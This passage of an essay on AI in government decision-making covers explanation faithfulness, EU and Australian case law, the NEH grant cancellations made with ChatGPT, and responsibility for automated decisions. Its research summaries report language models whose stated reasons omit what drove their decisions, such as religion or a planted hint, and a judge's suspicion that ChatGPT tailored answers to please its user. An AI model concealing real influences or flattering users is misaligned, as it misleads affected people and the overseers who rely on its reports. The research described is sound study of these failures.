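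A reason can justify a decision without having caused it. Researchers who study AI explanations similarly distinguish plausible explanations, which look reasonable to the reader, from faithful ones, which reflect how the system reached its result. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applies this distinction to law.

Many appeals need only a justification. A tribunal that decides the warehouse worker's claim afresh has to know whether the stated grounds are correct, not what the official was thinking. It matters whether the stated grounds are the real ones when a hidden ground would make the decision unlawful. For example, a mayor could refuse a bar licence to protect his own bar and hide that motive behind sound arguments about noise.

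*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) proposes a test: if a decision-maker calls a condition pivotal, changing that condition should change the outcome. For example, an insurer that refuses a driver a discount because of a recent accident should grant it once the driver has gone enough years without an accident.

Officials' written accounts often omit what produced the outcome. In the war-crimes experiment, none of the judges mentioned the sympathy that had influenced their decisions. Nobody can properly test one official by changing one fact in a file and resubmitting it, because he will remember the original. His letter is best read as a justification he is prepared to defend. Evidence of his motives has to come from elsewhere, such as his emails or his other decisions.

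### Explanations computed from a predictive model

With a predictive model, an agency can apply the test directly. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the model's output. Suppose an agency investigates anyone whose estimated probability of fraud is above 0.2, and its model calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = −3.2 + 0.8 × (late income reports) + 0.6 × (changes of address)

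A claimant who reported her income late twice and moved house once has a z of −3.2 + 1.6 + 0.6 = −1.

| Facts | z | Probability | Does the agency investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two late reports, one move | −1.0 | 0.27 | Yes |
| One late report, one move | −1.8 | 0.14 | No |
| Two late reports, no move | −1.6 | 0.17 | No |

The agency can truthfully tell her that it would have left her alone if she had reported late only once, or that it would have done so if she had not moved. The first explanation sounds fair, but the second reveals a rule that few parliaments would pass. Both describe the model accurately, so an agency that gives only one explanation can choose the one that sounds more respectable.

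Either explanation covers only the model's part in the decision. The official who later stopped her payments may have had other reasons, and the formula does not show why the developers included house moves. The agency can check a counterfactual by running the model again, even if the model is a black box. But methods that summarise which facts most affected a prediction may describe the model inaccurately, so researchers test them, for example by hiding the supposedly important facts and checking whether the prediction changes.

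### Rationales written by language models

A language model can write a fluent rationale for its own decision or for somebody else's. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested the rationales that seven models gave for their own decisions on job applications, loans and university admissions. The researchers created pairs of applications that differed in one detail, and looked for details that changed a model's decision but did not appear among its stated reasons.

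Over 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. When the two applicants in a pair received different decisions, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

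The loan applications were synthetic, and the model answered each version only once, so some decisions will have changed by chance, and in those cases there was no religious influence to report. But chance is very unlikely to explain the overall gap. A public body that favoured some religions in this way would be discriminating, and applicants could not tell this from its letters.

Other researchers plant a misleading hint in a question and check whether the model reports using it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) did this with 12 reasoning models, which write long working notes before their visible answer. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of these, the notes and the visible answer diverged, typically because the notes mentioned the hint and the answer did not. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Some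 models would have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint, so these figures do not measure concealment alone. They still suggest that an agency should keep the notes as well as the answer.

Measuring faithfulness is difficult. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an overall faithfulness rate of 69.7% or 82.6% for the same outputs, depending on which automatic method classifies them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that did not influence it.

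However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers help predict how they will behave. About 7% of explanations from frontier models were highly misleading, meaning that all the other models that used the explanation to predict behaviour got it wrong. For two very small models, the figure was about 15%. These findings are compatible with the results on religion, because an explanation can be a good guide to a model's usual behaviour and still omit one improper influence. If the 7% rate also applied to benefit decisions, an agency that sends 10,000 letters a year would send about 700 with highly misleading explanations.

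When a language model explains another system's result, it can misstate how a fact affected that result. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) had language models turn a predictive model's output into prose. Two small models correctly described whether a fact had counted for or against the person only 71–76% of the time. In most of these mistakes, the model presented a favourable fact as a reason for the adverse decision. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support that decision, a model could invent a reason. The two most expensive models were much more accurate.

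*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) found a cruder error in small models answering general-knowledge questions. When they gave a missing fact as the reason for rejecting an option, the fact was present about 32% of the time. A claimant can easily refute a letter that wrongly lists her medical certificate as missing, but she has no similar way to challenge an influence that the letter leaves out.

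### True reasons that lead to another refusal

Even a faithful reason can be useless to the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the $100,000 limit, and it owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone rules it out. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, correctly explained that the assets were too high. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, the agency will refuse it because of the home.

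Advice can work only if it addresses at least one changeable fact in every independent reason for refusal. Here the reasons are assets and home, and the model's explanation does not address the second. Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on 420 refusals under seven sets of rules, three of them for American benefits and student aid. When a refusal had several reasons, the strongest models' explanations covered enough of them 92–99% of the time, but many models struggled with four or more reasons. Checking whether the stated reason was true barely helped to find the explanations that failed.

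Those success rates are generous. An explanation passed if changing the facts it mentioned could reverse the refusal, even if it didn't say what the change was. The cases were also drawn from possible combinations of facts, not from real applicants. The remedy is fairly simple for rule-based automation. The software can list every condition the applicant fails, and the language model only has to put the list into plain words.

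### Can an auditor learn more from a model than from an official?

The case for auditing algorithms is that a model can answer the same question thousands of times. An auditor can change one detail in an application and run it again, and the model keeps no memory of the first version. Arcuschin and colleagues could detect a preference of 3.7 percentage points because they had 2,500 pairs to compare. An official who decides thirty cases a day would need about 167 working days to decide them all. Researchers can test officials by giving different people different versions, as in the Dutch experiments with surnames, but this shows a group's average tendency rather than one person's prejudice. A model's developers also leave records of the data, weights and threshold they chose, while an official makes such choices in his head.

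All this assumes that the auditor has access to the model. A supplier may claim that the model is a trade secret, and an agency may argue that publishing a fraud model would help fraudsters. Auditors also need expertise, and even IT specialists could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software in the Dutch child benefit and tax systems. An audit of the model alone also misses what officials do with its output. Cooper, by contrast, needed no technical access to assess the health department's reasons, because he had its notices and letters. An agency that wants the advantages of an auditable model should write access for independent auditors into the purchase contract.

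### What visa applicants in Canada could find out

Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort overseas applications for temporary resident visas by complexity. The model can automatically find a straightforward applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse a visa. Officers do not see the model's rules or analysis. The model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that an expert can read. Canada's National Research Council reviewed it and suggested trying more complex methods, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

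In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined who received that explanation. They compared the government's impact assessment and the Research Council's review with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, collected in September 2025. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the posts in the three topics that concerned these visas, about 5% of the total.

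The assessment refers to bias tests, audit trails and logs of officers' overrides, but much of this material is not public. The assessment does not explain in detail which facts the model uses or how it defines complexity. Only nine of its 65 risk questions require a long answer.

Applicants had much less information. One post described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for it. The refusal letter called his "assets and financial situation" insufficient without giving a figure that would have been enough. Other posters compared bank balances, wondered whether an American visa would help, and used strangers' waiting times to estimate their own. Applicants could apply again with more documents, but the refusal letter quoted in the study did not mention how the model had sorted the application, so the applicant had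 no basis for disputing it.

Das and colleagues conclude that the system is transparent to institutions and opaque to applicants. This is a fair description, but they cannot show that the model made things worse. Officers make every refusal, and they can send vague letters without a model. Reddit users are also not typical of applicants, and their theories about nationality are guesses. The study is more persuasive about waiting. The assessment rated the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", while applicants wrote about having to plan weddings, parents' visits and new jobs without knowing when they would get an answer. Automatic approval helps routine cases most, so people whose applications need more checking may save little time.

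### What Canada's AI register leaves out

A public register is meant to tell people which systems exist before they have a dispute involving one. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 federal organisations. They counted the answers in fixed fields and coded what the written descriptions revealed about data, office procedures and human discretion. The first author did the initial coding and the others discussed it, but they did not calculate how far independent coders would have agreed.

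The register records each system's purpose, users, developer and stage of development. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, 44% are still in development, and Microsoft supplies 46 of them. But 24.4% of entries do not specify what data the system uses. Entries seldom contain information on how staff learn to use a system, how they check its output or how often it is wrong. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system listed. Its entry has almost no information about how officers review the flags.

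Some tools may be missing from the register. Immigration officers use Chinook, which displays visa files in a simplified form, and lawyers have blamed it for generic refusals. The department says Chinook is an Excel-based tool and not AI. Das and colleagues could not find it in the register by name, although it may be listed under another description. A register that covered all software that significantly influences decisions would avoid the argument over what counts as AI.

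The researchers studied only the register, so they cannot tell whether training and checks are absent or just undocumented. The practical result is similar for a refused applicant, because an entry that names a system but not its role in her case gives her little to use in an appeal.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for public benefits, education, policing and migration. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

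The organisation that uses the system owes her this explanation, even if a supplier provided the system and an official made the final decision. But EU or national law can make exceptions, and a system that only does preparatory work may not count as high-risk unless it profiles people. Article 86 also does not expressly require an explanation of how the model weighed each fact. On a narrow reading, an agency could leave out the change of address and tell the claimant in the fraud example only that a model had selected her for investigation and that an official had then found undeclared income.

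The EU's Court of Justice set a more demanding standard under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in its February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a ten-euro-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet ran an automated credit check on her. The GDPR entitles people subject to such automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result.

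Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. But the explanation must also describe what was "actually applied", so a plausible story from a language model would not meet the standard if the credit check had worked differently. An agency that mentioned late reports but hid the effect of house moves would have trouble defending its explanation.

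The firm had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company claiming this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. National law may not automatically exclude access when a trade secret is at stake. The ruling answers part of the secrecy objection to audits, but only for people who know that an automated decision was made about them and are willing to pursue it.

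### Correcting one case and correcting the system

Suppose the fraud model counts every change of address twice because two databases record it, and 3,000 people lose their payments as a result. If 5% of them appeal and 60% of those appeals succeed, the tribunal corrects 3,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 90 decisions. The other 2,910 people remain without payments. Each tribunal member may see only a few of the cases and mistake the double counting for an isolated error, while the model continues to flag people.

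| | Correcting one case | Correcting the system |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The claimant objects | Someone finds a cause that cases share |
| Question | Was this decision right? | Who else did the same fault affect? |
| Evidence | Her file and the stated reasons | Stored data, old versions of the model, logs |
| Result | A new decision for her | A repaired system and a review of past decisions |

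Once the agency has repaired the count and rerun its stored cases, it has a list of everyone whose flag changes. Somebody has to review these files rather than reverse every decision automatically, since an official may have found real fraud after a mistaken flag. Where the flag led to a wrong decision, the agency has to restore payments and write to the people affected, including those who never complained. The corrected model may also flag people whom the old one missed, and the agency must then decide whether the law allows it to reopen decisions that went in their favour.

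None of this is possible if the agency has kept only the current model. The Research Council endorsed retraining Canada's visa model every three months, so an applicant who waits nine months for an answer may be asking about a version the department has already replaced.

Individual decisions can be corrected without correcting the policy behind them, and the reverse. Tribunals rejected Robodebt's income averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued. In the American grant case, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred the health department from implementing its new policy while the lawsuit continues. It did not restore the grants the department had already ended, because it was unclear whether the court had the power to do so. A Supreme Court justice had said in an earlier case that "vacating the guidance does not necessarily void decisions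 made under it". The department planned to use the money from the old grants to fund new projects. In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to hold funds, according to the case docket kept by Georgetown Law.

Appeals bodies may find it harder to spot shared faults as their caseloads grow. Boughey (2026) notes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have already greatly increased the work of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. An agency can learn more from the appeals it loses by recording the cause of each mistake as well as the outcome. Three successful appeals over the same wrong address count would then be enough to prompt a search of the other files.

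## Legal authority and responsibility for the decision

A tribunal can correct a decision only if one was made, and it often needs to know who made it. With paper files, neither point was often in doubt, because the official who reached the conclusion usually also signed the letter. When software writes the letter or computes the score, an agency can send out a result that none of its staff reached, under the name of someone who has never seen the case.

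### A letter that nobody had decided on

Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, had filed several tax returns late. By November 2014 he owed about 821,000 Australian dollars in tax and 335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, spoke to both men. He then typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system generated a letter and sent it from another place without him reading it first.

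The letter contained the sentence "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43", described the sum as including interest and set a deadline of 30 January 2015. Pintarich gave his bank a copy, borrowed the money and paid on the last day. By his reading of the letter, he had saved about $318,000. The tax office later told him that it had issued the letter in error, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

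In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich argued that the Australian Taxation Office had already used its power to cancel the interest on his debt when it sent him a letter, and could not use that power again. All three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia agreed with him that the letter offered to settle the whole debt, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses the conclusion. Celantano, the tax officer responsible for the letter, had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that such a large sum needed a more senior officer's approval, and he could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter.

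Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether Celantano was doing his ordinary job and whether outsiders would take the result for a decision. Celantano had the power to grant the request, was responsible for handling it, and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He also noted that several Australian departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, so the expectation that a decision involves human thought "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

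The majority had a point, since it would be odd if a template could accidentally waive hundreds of thousands of dollars of public money. But their rule lets an agency disown a letter using evidence of what an officer was thinking, which the person who relied on the letter cannot check. Pintarich might have had a claim in contract or estoppel (a doctrine that can hold someone to a statement another person has relied on). His lawyers took up these arguments only after the appeal judges asked about them, and the court refused to let him add them so late. In October 2018, Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success, according to Campbell (2018), in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

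The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare. Kerr doubted that they would be rare, and he has probably turned out to be right. The tax office's system only inserted typed details into fixed wording, whereas a language model can write the whole letter from a few notes. An official who sends that letter unread may have reached far fewer conclusions than it contains.

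If the majority's test were applied literally to a fully automated refusal, the agency would have made no decision for the claimant to appeal. She might first have to ask a court to order the agency to decide. Legislatures can prevent this by providing that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act as an example.

Australia has been working on a more general solution since the Robodebt inquiry, which recommended reforming the law on automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on a legal framework between November 2024 and January 2025. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change to privacy law will require privacy policies to describe the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. This will show people where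 automation occurs, but it won't settle whether a letter like the one Pintarich received binds the agency that sent it.

### When a score is the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

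The Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA's production of a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was worried that people would lack protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain anything because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

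The Australian judges examined what an official was thinking, in a case about the use of a power under a tax statute. The European judges examined the effect of a number, in a case about protection under data protection law. The rulings therefore do not contradict each other, but an agency could face both kinds of rule at once. A computer-generated refusal could be an automated decision under data protection law and yet, on the reasoning in *Pintarich*, not be an exercise of the agency's statutory power.

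The Court of Justice did not say how often a recipient must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. The Polish employment counsellors who changed fewer than one in a hundred of the categories their system assigned would very likely meet that test. An agency whose officials reject a tenth of the system's recommendations is a less clear case, and the answer may depend on whether they studied the files of the people whose recommendations they accepted. SCHUFA and the lender were also separate companies, whereas an agency that runs its own model both produces the score and makes the final decision. The gap that concerned the court is therefore smaller, though officials may still be unable to explain a model bought from a supplier.

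### Legal limits on deciding without people

The SCHUFA case concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, which in principle forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a benefit has legal effects. Picking a tax return for a routine check may not affect the taxpayer significantly enough, so the article might not cover much of the early sorting that agencies do with predictive models.

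Under the article's three exceptions, a solely automated decision is permissible if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. The first two are of little use to a benefits office, because it has no contract with claimants, and people who need the money can hardly consent freely. Agencies therefore depend mostly on legislation. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor room for assessment. A German office could automate a child benefit calculation on this basis, but not a judgement about undue hardship.

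Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities have long warned that a decision still falls under the article if an official merely confirms the automated result. The SCHUFA ruling goes further, holding that a credit score can itself be the decision even when a person issues the refusal.

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, rewrote these rules in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation what does and does not qualify.

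At the same time, the Act relaxed the prohibition. British organisations may automate most significant decisions as long as they tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health, ethnicity and religion. A British agency could therefore automate a decision about a parking permit more easily than one about the warehouse worker's disability claim, which depends on her medical records.

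The new test is better than the old wording because it writes the quality of a person's involvement into law instead of leaving it to guidance. But it still tests involvement rather than authority. An official may study every case carefully yet have no legal power to decide any of them, as happened with a large group of American grants.

### The end of 1,400 humanities grants

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, writers and organisations in the United States learned that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had cancelled their grants, worth over 100 million dollars in all. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) ruled the cancellations unlawful. Her opinion of 7 May 2026 uses emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to explain how they happened.

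Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power to award grants, but the chairperson normally has to wait for a recommendation from a council of 26 private citizens with knowledge of the humanities. Expert panels and staff review applications before they reach the council. An official who had worked at the agency for about two decades could remember only a couple of cancelled grants, and the recipients in his examples had broken the terms.

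After President Trump ordered agencies to end support for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the connection of every grant awarded since January 2021 to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March 2025, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office, met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties and had no earlier experience of government, grants or humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

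Fox then turned to grants that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted short descriptions from the agency's spreadsheet into ChatGPT, asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", and requested a yes or no with an explanation of under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read any of the applications.

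ChatGPT classified an edition of laws inscribed in ancient Rome as DEI because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It did the same for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra and a discussion series about Chinese American veterans. It did not classify a reading programme for veterans in West Texas as DEI, because the programme "focuses on veterans".

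Fox copied these explanations word for word into the lists he sent to Michael McDonald, the acting chairman. McDonald did not know that the explanations came from ChatGPT. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling projects whose stated rationale showed no connection with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice and kept only about 40 of the grants from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

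Fox sent the notices himself from addresses outside the agency. Each ended with McDonald's typed name, which McDonald had not typed himself but had allowed DOGE to use. The version McMahon quotes mentions the president's agenda and the agency's priorities, but not DEI or ChatGPT.

| Part in the decision | Who did it | What they had to go on | Legal power to end a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | NEH staff, then ChatGPT at Fox's request | For ChatGPT, a short description and an undefined term | None |
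| Choosing | Fox and Cavanaugh | The descriptions, keyword searches and the classifications | None |
| Signing | McDonald, whose name DOGE staff added | Lists with one-line explanations | Yes, within the limits of the statute |

The government's lawyers maintained that McDonald had made the final decision. McMahon did not believe it, partly because McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. She called his name on the letters a "fig leaf". McDonald had the formal authority, but DOGE made the decision in practice. Such an arrangement is often lawful when a superior adopts a subordinate's proposal, but here DOGE had overruled McDonald, and no statute gave it any power over NEH grants.

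That ground for the ruling would have applied even if Fox had not used AI. McMahon's other two grounds concern the criteria for the cancellations, so they would have applied even if the chairman had personally approved every cancellation on the same criteria. She held that cancelling grants for their perceived viewpoint, or for their association with the previous administration, violated freedom of speech. She also held that cancelling them because they concerned Black people, Jewish women or other protected groups violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

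The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and nobody could name a case in which Fox had disagreed with an explanation and spared the grant. She wrote that when a government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

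This part of the opinion matters most for other agencies, and it goes a little further than the facts required. Fox had testified that he agreed with ChatGPT on several of the disputed grants. He thought a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans was properly labelled DEI because it focused on a single race. His own keyword list also contained terms for racial minorities, Indigenous people, immigrants and gay people, so the government could not blame the discrimination on software alone. A harder case would be an agency that asks a neutral question, tests the system carefully and still unknowingly receives answers shaped by race. Under McMahon's wording, those answers would also be the government's own. That seems right for deciding whether the action can stand, but American equal protection law often requires proof of a discriminatory purpose, and it is less obvious whose purpose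 a court would examine in that case.

The case also does not show how much difference ChatGPT made. McMahon suspected, but did not find, that it had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. Fox and Cavanaugh might have cancelled many of the same grants if they had read the descriptions themselves. But ChatGPT made it quick to produce a separate reason for each of a thousand grants, including many that the agency's staff had considered unrelated to the president's orders.

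McMahon ordered the government to rescind the cancellations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026. The case was still open in late August.

The grant recipients benefited when the court found that the notices had no legal effect, but in the other country Pintarich lost his saving because a letter in the tax office's name recorded no decision. A rule that a decision counts only if the authorised person actually made it protects people from an unauthorised refusal, but under the same rule they can also lose something they believed the agency had granted.

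### Who has to oversee a high-risk system

The courts in these cases worked out afterwards who had made the decision. The EU's AI Act tries to settle some of this beforehand for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, here the agency that uses it.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two qualified people normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt some uses by police, immigration and border authorities from this requirement.

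Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The agency must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as public benefits, policing and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems that public authorities were already using must comply by 2 August 2030. A claimant may therefore have to wait until then for protection if the agency installed its model some years ago.

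The most useful requirement in Article 26 is that overseers have authority as well as competence. McDonald knew the subject and noticed that several of the explanations made no sense, so he had at least some of the required competence, but he had no power to make anyone act on his objections. An agency that took the article seriously would have to show that its overseers can reject a result without someone else reinstating it. The Act does not require evidence that oversight catches mistakes, which depends on what reviewers see and how much time they have. National administrative law still determines who may decide a claim, so a trained overseer may not be the person whose signature makes a refusal valid.

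### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Courts can declare a decision invalid without settling who deserves blame for it. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the outcome. A disability claim already passed through a dozen people before agencies bought AI models, and AI involves more, such as the supplier's engineers and the official who wrote the prompt.

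Thompson did not think this excused anyone. He would ask what each official contributed, what she knew or should have known, and whether anyone had forced her, rather than put all the blame on the person at the top or divide it equally. An official is not excused because somebody else would have done the same thing in her place. On this view, McDonald bears some responsibility because he could have refused to lend his name to letters he partly disagreed with, even though McMahon called him "powerless" and his refusal would probably not have saved any grants. Fox bears more, because he chose the question and knew that he had not defined its main term.

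The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. We hold people responsible for what they can control, and control requires knowing enough to foresee what will happen. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse. But a learning machine keeps changing its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither of them can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society would have to give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

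His argument fits public administration less well than it seems to. Neither Robodebt nor the template that produced Pintarich's letter learned. Many predictive models in government stay fixed between training runs, so the agency can test the version it is using. Fox could not have predicted ChatGPT's answer about the Dutch house, but he could easily have foreseen that a vague question about hundreds of unread projects would produce some absurd answers.

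Responsibility also does not require foreseeing which individuals will be harmed. An agency that knows its model's error rate can foresee roughly how many claimants it will wrong. If it goes ahead without a way to find and correct the errors, the people who approved the system are responsible for that choice. The responsibility gap is then limited to harm from faults that careful testing would not have revealed. Human institutions also cause such harm, for instance when a doctor's report follows the best knowledge of its time and later proves wrong. AI may make it more frequent because a model can pick up patterns that nobody thought to test for.

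In practice, blame may fall on the wrong person more often than on nobody. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technical system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators at first put much of the blame on the operators, but a light on the control panel had misled the operators into thinking that a valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent a command to close it.

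A caseworker who has two minutes to check a model's recommendation could easily end up in the same position, because her name is on the refusal and the file shows that she confirmed it. Article 26 could make this worse if an agency appoints an overseer mainly to have somebody to blame. It could also help, if its requirement that overseers have authority and support gives her grounds to refuse the role until she has both. In the grants case, the government tried to shift the blame to ChatGPT instead, which was easier for a judge to reject because ChatGPT can't have duties to the public.

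### Whether the institution always remains answerable

Some lawyers think the worry about gaps in responsibility is unnecessary, because the institution remains answerable even when no individual is to blame. A benefits agency has a legal duty to decide claims correctly, whether it uses clerks, contractors or a model. If a refusal is unlawful, a court can set it aside without deciding who was at fault. Australia's government repaid the Robodebt money even though the court that approved the first settlement saw little evidence that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. McMahon's ruling on ChatGPT's classifications rests on the same idea.

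This reply is largely right about what the law should do, but the *Pintarich* ruling shows that the law does not always do it. The tax office had designed the template, authorised the officer and sent the letter, yet it could treat the promise in that letter as not its own decision. This gap came from a legal doctrine about mental processes, so a legislature could close it without solving any philosophical problem about machines.

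An institution can also be legally responsible for a decision even when nobody is able to hold it to account. In July 2025, before the grant recipients had access to internal documents, McMahon thought they had not shown that they were likely to win their claim that DOGE lacked authority. The government then produced 27 documents as its complete record of the cancellations, none of which mentioned ChatGPT or the criteria for choosing grants. It handed over about 3,700 more only after she ordered a proper search. Those documents and the testimony persuaded her that DOGE had made the decisions. The recipients also complained that officials had failed to preserve messages on Signal, a private messaging app. McMahon assumed for the sake of argument that some were lost, but imposed no penalty because the recipients had not shown that the loss harmed their case.

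Large national associations and a class of more than a thousand people could pay for that legal challenge, or find lawyers willing to take it on. The warehouse worker probably could not. Even successful claimants may bear some of the cost. The Clearinghouse reports that in August 2026 McMahon ordered 2.5% of the grant payments to be set aside in case the recipients' lawyers later win a share. The lawyers had asked for 15%.

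Holding the institution liable does not by itself change how its staff behave, because taxpayers fund the compensation and the official who wrote a careless prompt may have moved to another agency by the time a court rules. Fining that official would not necessarily help, since staff who fear personal liability may follow every recommendation the system makes. It would be more practical for the agency to name the official with legal power to approve each system's criteria, and to record every change with a date and an author. If the NEH had kept such a record and opened it to the grant recipients, they could have read Fox's question in April 2025 without waiting for a court order.

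## Decisions taken by groups: legislatures, committees and public consultations

An agency can name one official who is accountable for a decision, but a parliament, a city council or an appeals panel decides by vote, and its members may vote the same way for different reasons. AI can change such a decision even when people cast all the votes.

### What a group adds

Suppose a city council has to decide whether to close a shopping street to cars. If nine councillors each judge the plan independently, one councillor's mistake need not settle the result. The councillors also represent people who want different things, such as shopkeepers who fear losing customers and parents who want a safe route to school. They can bargain, and one might accept the closure in return for a new bus stop in her district. Because they argue in public, residents can respond to their reasons and remember at the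 next election who voted for what.

Only the first of these benefits is about accuracy. No expert can calculate how much trade a quiet street is worth.

If a language model summarises residents' letters for this council, it affects which interests councillors hear about. If it acts as a drafter or mediator, it proposes the wording they bargain over. If it advises individual councillors, it affects whether their judgements are still independent.

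### Nine votes and one adviser

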